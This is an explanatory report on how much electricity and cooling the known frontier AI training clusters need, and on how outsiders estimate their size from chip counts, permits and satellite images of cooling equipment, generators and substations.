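# Power, size and cooling of known frontier AI training clusters

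## What is being measured: runs, clusters and sites

Training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes thousands of specialized chips working together on one calculation for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centers, buildings that house, power and cool computers. This report covers how physically large the machines behind the leading models have been and whether an outsider would have noticed them. AI companies seldom give a full answer, but for some of these machines an outsider can work one out from company papers, building permits and satellite images.

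Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. In 2019 a system with more than 10,000 AI chips was rare. By March 2025 the largest they knew of was Colossus in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts (MW, millions of watts). The research group Epoch AI reported in *AI data centers* in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

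Some people want governments to monitor large training runs, and satellite images can help only if those runs need a facility large enough to stand out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) both consider using such images to find data centers that a country has not declared.

### From chip to site

An accelerator is a chip specialized for AI computation, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A server is a computer containing several accelerators, plus ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia's DGX H100, a common type from 2023 on, contains eight H100 GPUs, weighs 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), according to NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*. That maximum is the server's rated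 power, and its measured draw is usually lower.

Servers stand in racks, which are cabinets about two meters tall. Nvidia recommends four DGX H100s per rack, for a total of 40.8 kW. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's newer NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kW on half a square meter of floor, while a rack in a data center without AI work commonly uses 10 kW.

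A cluster is a set of accelerators on a network fast enough for them to work on one job. The network keeps clusters compact. In Nvidia's design, no cable in the main network may be longer than 50 meters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta cluster in which each rack holds 16 GPUs, 192 racks form a pod of 3,072, and eight pods in the same building form a cluster of about 24,000. The links between pods have less bandwidth than the links inside them, so Meta arranges the work to limit traffic between pods. Other clusters fill only part of a building or spread over several. A site is the whole campus, with all its buildings and equipment. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle equips for OpenAI, covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers).

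A training run is one job that trains a model, and it may use only part of a cluster. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on at most 16,000 of the 24,000 GPUs in a cluster. Companies use the rest of a site to run experiments and answer users' requests on the same kinds of chips. Ostrovsky (2026) shows in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing at each of three developers, including OpenAI.

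Mixing up figures for runs, clusters and sites can cause large errors. Suppose a developer trains a model on 8,000 accelerators in a cluster of 10,000, on a site with 40,000. If each accelerator needs 2 kW including its share of servers, network and cooling, which is roughly right for an H100, the run needs 16 MW, the cluster 20 MW and the site 80 MW. A journalist who finds the site's permit and writes that the model "took 80 MW" is wrong by a factor of five. An analyst who estimates the training computation by multiplying 40,000 chips by the length of the run makes the same error. Outsiders can see the site in satellite images, but the developer's paper usually describes the run. A conspicuous site doesn't mean the run needed one, since the same 8,000 chips could have gone into a much smaller building.

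A site's size can also understate the scale of a training run, because one run can be spread over many smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues point to the growing success of this approach. Epoch AI's best guess in late 2025 was that companies would mostly keep each run at one site for the following two years, because single sites were growing fast enough.

Chip counts are hard to compare across years because a chip from 2026 does several times the work of one from 2022, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines this unit as the combined peak speed of all the accelerators in 8-bit arithmetic, the short number format now usual in large training runs, divided by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication.) The unit measures capacity rather than work done. In the main stages of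 the Llama 3 run, Meta measured its GPUs running at 38 to 43 percent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Following one watt

Facility power is the total electricity a data center draws through its substation. Epoch AI estimates that when a site with recent Nvidia servers runs at full load, about 0.71 watts of each watt of facility power go to computing equipment, which is called IT power. The other 0.29 watts run pumps, fans, chillers and lights, or are lost as heat in transformers and power supplies. Server power is the part of IT power that goes into the AI servers, about 0.63 watts. Network switches, storage and management machines use the rest of the IT power. Only 0.41 watts reach the accelerators, because the servers' processors, memory, network cards and fans also use power.

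A phrase like "a 200 MW data center" is ambiguous unless it specifies which level it refers to. In March 2026, when two buildings were operating at Abilene, Epoch AI put the site at 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, and both figures are correct.

The usual measure of the gap between a facility's total power and its IT power is power usage effectiveness, or PUE, the subject of an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026). PUE is the energy the whole facility uses over some period, divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.0, cooling and losses would use no energy. An analyst estimating how large a grid connection a site needs has to use the ratio of capacities instead, which Epoch AI calls peak PUE. For Abilene it is 288 divided by 206, or 1.4. Peak PUE tends to be a little higher than the yearly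 average, because cooling works hardest on hot days. Neither ratio includes all the power used for cooling, because the fans inside the servers count as IT equipment.

A site's capacity also differs from the power it uses. Nvidia tells customers to plan for servers that run at or near their maximum continuously, but large AI sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent of capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. Power use can also change suddenly. Meta's engineers found that when all the GPUs in a run paused together, for instance to save a copy of the model, the data center's power use could change at once by tens of megawatts.

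### Why the heat gives the power away

Almost all the electricity a cluster uses becomes heat. Computers store no energy in their answers. Current warms the circuits it flows through, and the air moved by the fans warms as it slows down. Only a trace of the energy leaves the building as light in fiber-optic cables or as noise. Nvidia's planning guide lists a DGX H100's heat output as 34,804 British thermal units per hour, which equals its power draw of 10,200 watts.

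That heat has to go outdoors, or the chips soon overheat. For air cooling, Nvidia asks for at least 4.4 cubic meters of air per minute for every kilowatt. The invented cluster of 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 DGX H100 servers would therefore need about 57,000 cubic meters a minute, the volume of more than twenty Olympic swimming pools. Newer racks are too dense to cool with air alone, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which carries it out of the computer rooms.

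Equipment outside the building releases the heat. A chiller is a large refrigeration unit, a cooling tower evaporates water, and a dry cooler blows air over pipes of warm liquid. Almost all the electricity a site uses leaves as heat, so a site that uses more power needs more or larger units, and researchers can estimate its power from satellite images of them. One exception is Amazon's standard data center, which Epoch AI notes has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as racks get denser.

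### How much is a megawatt?

People usually compare large amounts of power to the power used by homes. The average residential customer in the United States used 10,457 kilowatt-hours in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which is equivalent to a constant draw of 1.2 kW. The table divides each amount of power by that figure to get a number of homes.

| Facility power | US homes with the same average use | Comparison |
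|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 840 | About 500 H100s with everything they need |
| 20 MW | 17,000 | The invented 10,000-chip cluster |
| 150 MW | 125,000 | One of the buildings at Abilene |
| 1,000 MW (1 gigawatt) | 840,000 | The average electricity use of Seattle |

The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts a conventional data center at around 10 to 25 MW and a large AI-focused one at 100 MW or more. So 20 MW is an ordinary size, and 150 MW is well beyond it. Comparisons with homes vary with the household assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), for example, equates a gigawatt with around a million US homes, which implies about 1 kW each. These comparisons also slightly overstate a data center's consumption, because they set a site's maximum draw against a home's average use.

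The power needed per H100-equivalent varies with the type of chip. The two buildings at Abilene had the computing capacity of about 255,000 H100s on 288 MW, or 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent. Actual H100s would have needed nearly twice as much power.

### Conspicuous and identified

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how data centers become harder to recognize from the outside as they get smaller. At 100 H100-equivalents, the facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container with outdoor air-conditioning units like those at many shops. At 1,000, it needs chillers like those of a hospital or hotel. At 10,000, which they take to mean about 10 MW, it needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, though the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. That much cooling equipment is unusual for a building that size, since cooling towers in the United States are common on very large commercial buildings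 and rare on smaller ones.

They conclude that satellites can mostly find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents and above if nobody is trying to hide them. They acknowledge that the evidence for this threshold is thin. The evidence comes from one experiment by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

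It is also easier to recognize a data center than to tell that it is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and US cryptocurrency mines alone add more than a hundred sites with a similar steady demand for power. An analyst could probably tell that the hypothetical 20 MW cluster was in a data center but would have no reason to investigate further. A facility is conspicuous if outsiders would notice from satellite images, public records or local reporting that it is unusually large.

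A facility counts as identified, whatever its size, if public evidence ties it to a named AI developer or a particular training run. Epoch AI's database covers 96 large AI sites and gives at least a rough location for each. It names the owner of the chips at 86 and the users at only 71, and it marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. Epoch AI estimated that DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia had the capacity of 280,000 H100s in early 2026, more than Colossus had a year before, but listed neither an owner nor a user. A small facility can be identified if a developer announces which model it trained there.

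The company using a site can change, so even a confident attribution needs a date. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, the original Memphis site, but xAI trained its own model Grok 4 there in 2025.

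## Working out megawatts from a chip count

The most direct way to estimate a cluster's power is to start from the number of accelerators. An analyst multiplies that number by the power of one accelerator and its share of the server, then adds the rest of the computing equipment, then cooling and electrical losses. With the factors that Epoch AI uses, the calculation is:

facility power = number of accelerators × server power per accelerator × 1.14 × peak PUE

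The manufacturer's data sheet lists the server's power. The DGX H100 is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per GPU, of which the GPU accounts for 700 W. If a data sheet covers only the chip, the analyst has to scale up the chip's rating. Epoch AI calculates that an NVL72 rack needs 1.53 times the combined rating of its 72 GPUs. The same ratio for the DGX H100 is 1.82.

Epoch AI took the factor of 1.14, which adds the rest of the IT power, from Nvidia's reference design for clusters of NVL72 racks. It checked the factor with experts and applies it to every type of chip.

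For peak PUE, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has evidence of a different value. The 1.4 is the average of two published figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, a data center research body, for facilities of 30 MW or more, and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis for a typical rented facility with recent Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI uses a lower value for the largest cloud companies because their buildings are more efficient. Google's data centers, for example, averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025.

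### An example with 100,000 H100s

In 2024 several companies were racing to build clusters of 100,000 H100s. The table applies the formula to a cluster of that size.

| Level | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone | 100,000 × 700 W | 70 MW |
| Server power | 100,000 × 1,275 W | 128 MW |
| IT power | 128 MW × 1.10 to 1.14 | 140 to 145 MW |
| Facility power, large cloud company | 145 MW × 1.2 | 174 MW |
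| Facility power, other operators | 145 MW × 1.4 | 203 MW |

The lower IT figure comes from SemiAnalysis's *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). It counts 700 W for each GPU and about 575 W for that GPU's share of the server's processors, network cards and power supplies, then adds about 10 percent to that total for storage, switches and other machines. For 100,000 GPUs, this comes to 140 MW, which Patel and Nishball round up to about 150 MW. They also noted that no single building then had room for a new deployment of that size, so a 100,000-GPU cluster generally meant several buildings on one campus.

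Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026) got nearly the same result when they planned a real data center. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, they calculated that 150 MW of IT power would support 108,000 H100s, or 1.39 kW each. Patel and Nishball's numbers give 1.40 kW and Epoch AI's give 1.45 kW. The assumptions differ more than the totals. Meta budgeted only 1.1 kW of server power per H100, well below the rating, but added about 26 percent for everything else.

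Epoch AI considers estimates based on a known chip count more trustworthy than estimates based on cooling equipment. It believes that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates, across both methods, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### Why published figures disagree

The cluster in the example needs 70 MW, 128 MW, 150 MW or 200 MW, depending on the level, and writers sometimes mix the levels up.

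A report on future data centers in *Compute in America*, a 2024 series from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives two different power figures for the largest clusters then under construction, which had around 100,000 accelerators. The summary puts their consumption at "tens of megawatts", which is true only of the chips by themselves. The main text gives "hundreds of MW", which is about right for the facilities. The appendix assumes an average of 1,020 W of server power per GPU and a PUE of 1.3, or 133 MW for 100,000 GPUs before counting switches and storage. Someone who read only the summary and assumed a 50 MW facility would have underestimated its power by a factor of three or four.

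The operator's PUE can also change the answer by 30 MW, as the last two rows of the table show. Using the manufacturer's rating instead of measured power changes it more.

### Rated and measured power

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured how far one server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory stayed below its rated power. The team trained an image classifier twice, in batches of 512 images and then 4,096, and trained a system built on Llama 2 13B to answer questions about pictures. For comparison, they ran a stress test that kept the GPUs and CPUs as busy as possible.

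| What the server was doing | Median power |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 kW |
| Training the image classifier, 512 images at a time | 4.7 kW |
| Training the image classifier, 4,096 images at a time | 6.3 kW |
| Training the language model | 7.9 kW |
| Stress test | 8.4 kW |
| Manufacturer's rating | 10.2 kW |

Even the stress test stayed about 18 percent below the rating. Power and energy need separate estimates. In the two classifier runs, the server drew more power with the larger batches but used a quarter as much energy, because it finished in about 5 hours instead of 26.

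Most of the gap probably lies outside the GPUs. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) found in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* that H100s drew an average of 696 W each under a stress test, almost exactly their rating. If the GPUs at Brookhaven drew the same power, the rest of that server used just under 3 kW of the 4.6 kW that the server's rating allows for it.

GPUs in a cluster, unlike those in a single server, also wait for data from other machines. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the Brookhaven data with power records that the company Sustainable Metal Cloud published for training jobs on up to 64 servers. Across nine jobs, no server type averaged more than 76 percent of its rating. The 64 servers training a 175-billion-parameter language model averaged 7.7 kW each, close to the 7.8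 kW for the language model on the single server at Brookhaven.

Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a server's average power from the amount of computation it does:

average power = idle power + β × log(x) / (α + log(x))

Here x is the number of FLOP each server performs per training step, and α sets how quickly power rises with x. For language models, β was found to be 6.89 kW and idle power 1.86 kW. As x grows, predicted power rises from idle and flattens out toward a ceiling of 8.75 kW.

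Newkirk and colleagues compared three ways to estimate the energy of each job. Their formula was off by 11.4 percent on average. Multiplying the GPUs' rated power by the running time was off by 27 percent, because it leaves out the rest of the server. Using the server's rated power was off by 37 percent, because servers don't draw that much. The formula was off by only 5.4 percent on four jobs they hadn't used to fit it. Their largest job used 512 GPUs, but leading models train on tens of thousands, so the formula's accuracy at that scale is unknown.

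Newer chips can draw close to their rated power. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, measured Nvidia's B200, rated at 1,000 W, and B300, rated at 1,100 W. While training a vision transformer, an image model with the same basic design as a language model, the B200 drew 93 percent of its rating and the B300 drew 92 percent. While training ResNet-50, an older kind of image model, they drew only 58 and 46 percent. ResNet-50 breaks its work into many small calculations, and Zand and colleagues infer that the chips sit idle between them. The researchers measured one GPU in each eight-GPU server and assumed that the others drew the same power.

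For whole facilities, researchers have had to rely mostly on simulation. Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power of H100 servers ten times a second while fine-tuning a language model and training an image generator, and used the data to simulate a year at a data center with 10 MW of such servers. Its power peaked at 7.3 MW even when every server was busy, and averaged 5.9 MW when servers were busy 80 percent of the time. These results depend on the two jobs, neither of which kept the servers near their limits. A large, carefully tuned training run would probably draw more.

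Meta's paper describes a data center with 83,000 GB200 GPUs in five buildings and about 150 MW of IT power. Nvidia rates each GPU at up to 1,200 W, but Meta planned for a limit of 960 W. In Meta's simulations, a GPU limited to 1,000 W loses only about 5 percent of its speed. The power saved can run additional GPUs. Meta also set aside 49 kW per rack, although a rack would need 72 kW if every component drew its maximum at once. After installation, the engineers measured racks during model training and found enough spare power to raise the GPU limit to 1,020 W.

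An outsider who relies on the chip's rated power would therefore overestimate this site's IT power. At 1,200 W per GPU, Epoch AI's factors give 174 MW, about 16 percent more than the actual 150 MW. An analyst can also estimate how many chips a site holds by dividing its IT power by the chip's rating and the overhead factors. For Meta's 150 MW, that gives about 72,000 GPUs, but the site has 83,000.

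### Capacity or average draw

Whether to use rated or measured power depends on the question. Substations and cooling plants, like the grid connection, have to match the site's capacity, so capacity is also the relevant figure for judging whether outsiders would notice a facility. The formula with rated power is suitable for estimating it, though an operator like Meta may fit more chips into the same capacity.

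Energy use, electricity bills and emissions depend on average draw. If the 100,000 H100s train a language model and their servers draw 7.9 kW each, as at Brookhaven, the servers use 99 MW in total. With the same overheads as before, IT power is 113 MW and the facility uses about 158 MW, which is 78 percent of its 203 MW capacity. Patel and Nishball's estimate of 1.59 terawatt-hours a year is equivalent to a constant 182 MW, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a typical year. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s training for 90 days would use 49 gigawatt-hours, but a planner who used the servers' rating would expect 68.

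The error is larger for servers that answer users' requests, because they spend much of their time waiting. *From Servers to Sites*, a 2026 paper on planning for such servers, found that assuming rated power overestimated their energy use by more than 3.5 times. At a site that mixes training with serving users, the error will fall between the two.

Even utilities don't always know what a site's stated megawatts include. An employee of a Virginia utility told Newkirk and colleagues that the biggest problem with AI facilities was not knowing how much power a site with a stated 100 MW would really use. The figure might describe equipment already running or include expansions that the owner hopes to pay for later.

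### Mistakes in counting chips

The formula is only as good as the chip count, and errors there can be larger than any error in the overheads.

Companies often announce the number of chips a site will hold when complete, but most large sites open in stages, and some never reach the announced size. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the Uptime Institute judged that 51 percent of the giant projects proposed between 2021 and 2024 would shrink or never be built. An announced chip count can support an estimate of planned power, but estimating current power requires evidence that the chips are installed and running.

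A training run also uses fewer chips than its cluster contains, even when the whole cluster is devoted to it. Patel and Nishball explain that one failed GPU, network card or cable connector can put a whole server out of action. They estimate that in a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first network link would fail within about 26 minutes. Repairs take hours or days, so operators keep spare servers switched on and ready to take over. The cluster's chip count includes the spare and broken servers, but neither contributes to training.

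Another mistake is to treat H100-equivalents as physical chips. Meta estimates that each of its GB200 GPUs does the work of 2.4 H100s in training, so its 83,000 GPUs match about 200,000 H100s. Multiplying 200,000 by the power of an H100 gives about 290 MW of IT power, nearly twice what the site has. Conversions can also be off by a factor of two if they use the speed on the chip's data sheet, because Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation. These are double the speeds that apply to most training.

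The name GB200 also causes confusion. In Nvidia's standard design, a GB200 "superchip" combines two GPUs with one CPU, and an NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources write phrases like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Reading that figure as superchips doubles both the chip count and the power estimate, while reading it as racks gives 3.6 million GPUs.

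A known power figure can help show how many GPUs a GB200 count represents. If Meta's 83,000 GB200s had been standard superchips, with two GPUs each, the site would have had 166,000 GPUs. At Meta's limit of 1,020 W per GPU, the GPUs alone would have drawn 169 MW, more than the 150 MW Meta had for all its computing equipment.

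## Reading power and area from outside the site

An analyst can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, because the computers can't use much more power than that equipment can carry away as heat. Epoch AI does this when it doesn't know how many chips a site has. Its staff find the site in satellite images, identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, convert the count into megawatts of heat, and use that to estimate IT power.

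### Recognizing a data center

From above, a data center looks like a warehouse, a large building with a flat, often white roof. Epoch AI tells them apart by the equipment outside. Cooling units are usually rectangles with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, which usually burn diesel, stand in a row along the building. In the United States, the substation, where power arrives from the grid, looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it.

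The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, gives further ways to identify equipment and buildings. Backup generators have no fans, so an analyst can tell them from cooling units. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Substations are harder to spot in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where operators may put them indoors.

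Data centers are easier to find in images when analysts know roughly where to look. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings on it from an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find large data centers without such a lead, because the buildings can look too generic. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites above 10 MW, because cooling towers can help distinguish them from other buildings. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have one. Below about 5 MW, large towers aren't economical, so analysts can't rely on this clue.

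A confirmed data center may not be used for AI, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to show whether it is (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). The amount of cooling can still help to tell. At a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, two of the three zones have enough cooling for AI servers and the third doesn't, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

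### From fans to megawatts

The analyst next identifies the type of cooling. A cooling tower is a large block with a few fans, each several meters across. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans, and those at Abilene have 24 each. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors and send their heat to towers outside, so only the towers are visible.

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas that predict a unit's capacity from features visible in an image, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the space the unit takes up. Chillers and towers have separate formulas. The rest is arithmetic:

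IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead corrects for heat that the cooling equipment removes but that doesn't come from the computers, such as heat from lights and power supplies. Without it, the estimate of IT power would be too high. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE then gives facility power, as it does when the estimate starts from a chip count.

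### Google's site in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the method with a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter, and the model's estimate for them is 210.5 MW of cooling. To check this estimate, Epoch AI used a state permit that lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute.

Converting a flow of water into megawatts requires an assumption about how much the water cools in the tower. By industry convention, every 3 gallons per minute count as one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) per hour. This corresponds to cooling the water by 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 °C). Three gallons of water weigh 25 pounds, so cooling them by 10 degrees releases 250 BTU, and doing that every minute releases 15,000 BTU per hour.

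| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flow to tower tons | 144,480 / 3 | 48,160 tons |
| Tons to heat per hour | 48,160 × 15,000 BTU | 722 million BTU per hour |
| Tons to megawatts | 48,160 × 4,396 W | 211.7 MW |

The model and the permit agree to within 1 percent, but the permit's figure covers two buildings and the image shows one. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from Nebraska's environmental regulator, gives a total flow of 144,480 gallons per minute for 14 towers in two buildings. The towers have 28 fan cells, each handling 5,160 gallons per minute, or 7.6 MW of heat. If the seven towers in the image removed 210.5 MW, each cell would have to handle twice that much heat. The model's output therefore almost certainly covers both buildings, or about 106 MW of cooling each.

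Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), which puts IT power at 79 MW per building, supports this reading. Lights and power supplies alone would not explain the whole difference between 106 and 79 MW. Part of it probably comes from the unit. A ton of refrigeration is 12,000 BTU per hour, and a tower ton is a quarter larger because a tower normally also removes the heat from the chiller's compressor. Without that quarter, the towers at each building could remove about 85 MW of heat from inside it, which fits 79 MW of IT power plus some losses. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI usually assumes for Google, each building needs about 95 MW in total.

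### How well the method works

Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity were almost exactly right in the two cases where it obtained the true figure. In other cases, it compared the cooling model's results with reference values such as IT power estimated from a chip count, and the results were 77 to 118 percent of those values. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit the reference data after finding larger errors.

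In principle the error could be bigger, because manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. An image can't show fan speed, for example. Epoch AI judges that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4, so an estimate of 100 MW probably represents between 71 and 140 MW, and one site in five falls outside that range. The Federation of American Scientists gives a wider range for the original Colossus, where Epoch AI's calculations ran from about 200 to 500 MW and the published capacity was 300 MW. Estimates like these can easily distinguish a 20 MW facility from a 200 MW one, but they can't show whether a company that announced 250 MW has installed only 200.

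The largest known error came from mistaking one type of cooling for another. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which blow air over pipes and evaporate no water. A fan in a cooling tower removes much more heat than a similar fan moving dry air, so the formula overestimated each fan's capacity. Epoch AI caught the mistake because the result was so implausible, but a smaller error of the same kind could go unnoticed.

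The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, because they have no obvious fans when seen from above. Epoch AI can recognize these buildings by their shape but leaves them out of its cooling model. For these buildings, analysts have to rely on other evidence, such as backup generators. According to Epoch AI, the plans for one of the Amazon sites that serve Anthropic include 238 backup generators.

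### Permits, generators and the grid

A data center in the United States normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and many states and counties publish these permits online. The permit gives the number and size of the generators. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site during a power cut, so their combined capacity is a second estimate of facility power.

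In Omaha, the 81 main generators that NDEE lists for the two buildings can burn about 2,000 million BTU of diesel per hour, or 590 MW of heat. Large diesel generators typically convert 35 to 40 percent of that heat into electricity, so these could supply roughly 205 to 235 MW. Epoch AI's figures imply about 190 MW of facility power for both buildings. The generators could carry that load with a few units to spare, so the two methods support each other.

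The check works because the 2025 document leaves out equipment that Google hadn't yet installed. The construction permit that Nebraska issued for the same site in 2023 allowed 176 main generators, and an analyst who had only that permit would have estimated more than twice the power. In July 2026, the state proposed to allow another 76 main generators and 24 more cooling towers (Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, *Westwood Solutions LLC*). Two months earlier, Epoch AI had seen only cleared land where it expects the site's fourth and fifth buildings. The permits are in the name of Westwood Solutions, so a search for "Google" could miss them.

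Generator capacity can also understate a site's power demand. Epoch AI finds that some operators install far less backup than the site needs at its peak, and that this is increasingly common among the largest AI data centers.

Some sites also burn gas in turbines for their main supply, which requires an air permit as well. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) compared the permit with the equipment at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second site in Memphis. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines with controls for nitrogen oxides, harmful gases formed when fuel burns. Construction fell behind, and by August the company had 69 temporary turbines there, most without the controls. Their combined rating was 1,771 MW, while the computers needed nearly 1,000 MW, so using the turbines' rating as an estimate of the site's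 power would have given a figure more than half too high. The turbines stand about 1.5 kilometers from the data center, across the state line, so Tennessee's permit records wouldn't have shown them.

Gauld and colleagues detected the turbines' emissions from space using TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the continental United States every hour. They averaged two weeks of measurements at a time to distinguish the plume from the city's pollution. They calibrated the results against seven power plants that measure their own emissions, because the uncorrected estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78. From March to mid-August 2026 the turbines emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times the amount expected from the permit. Emissions rose later than the number of turbines did, which suggests that many were idle at first. The method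 wouldn't work at a site that followed its permit, because TEMPO couldn't detect such low emissions.

The size of a site's substations gives another estimate of its power. At the original Colossus, the local utility published an annotated satellite image that marked a planned 150 MW substation. The Federation of American Scientists found a second substation of about the same size in a later image and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement of a further 150 MW for the site. However, a substation can also serve unrelated neighbors, and its size doesn't account for power that the site generates for itself.

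Grid operators and utilities publish some requests from large new customers, which can reveal a project early. But the requested megawatts may include expansions that never happen, as the Virginia utility employee described. When Epoch AI has several kinds of evidence, it compares them. It had six estimates of facility power for each building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

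### What satellite images can and can't show

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels, so one of Omaha's 5.5-meter fans is smaller than a pixel. The images are good for dating construction because they are updated often and show land clearing, roads and the outlines of large buildings. The Federation of American Scientists used them to check announcements about a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, said on October 15, 2024 that work had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground.

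Khazna's next claim was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the steel structures were complete, but a sharper image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations. The steel didn't look nearly complete until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its target opening date also slipped from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

The Federation of American Scientists advises using satellite images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less to identify generators, substations and cooling units. Epoch AI needs 30 centimeters or less to count the small fans on a chiller. At 30 centimeters, a 5.5-meter cooling tower fan is about 18 pixels wide, and a one-meter chiller fan is about three. Google Earth shows sharp images for free, but users can't choose the date. A recent image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds can spoil it.

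Very sharp images can also show whether a building is running. A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves colored fringes. Epoch AI used those fringes, along with parked cars and water vapor above the towers, to judge when buildings at the Huawei campus started operating. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay in a narrow temperature range all day, which infrared satellites could detect. HotSat-2, a commercial infrared satellite launched in March 2026, has pixels as small as 3.5 meters.

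Satellite images cannot show how many chips are inside a building. Images taken during construction come closest, because the foundations can show where the rows of racks will stand.

### Four meanings of "area"

Announcements often include a size in square feet or acres, and it may refer to any of four things.

| Area | What it includes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hall | The floor where the racks stand, with the aisles between them | Floor plans, or images of the foundations |
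| Building floor | Every floor of the building, including electrical rooms and offices | Building permits and property records, or the roof outline times the number of stories |
| Developed ground | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, substations, roads and parking | An outline drawn on a satellite image |
| Land parcel | Everything inside the property line, including empty land | Property records or company announcements |

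Sources use terms inconsistently. The Federation of American Scientists uses "data hall" for a whole building, but Khazna's 20 data halls at Ajman, each 5 MW, are parts of a single building. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, so the developed land at a single site may be in several separate patches.

The area of the computer hall depends mainly on how much power each rack uses. Each of the Omaha buildings has 79 MW of IT power. With conventional 10 kW racks, a building would need 7,900 of them, covering about 4,000 square meters at half a square meter each, not counting aisles. The NVL72 rack that SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* describes uses 120 kW, so a building would need about 660, covering about 330 square meters.

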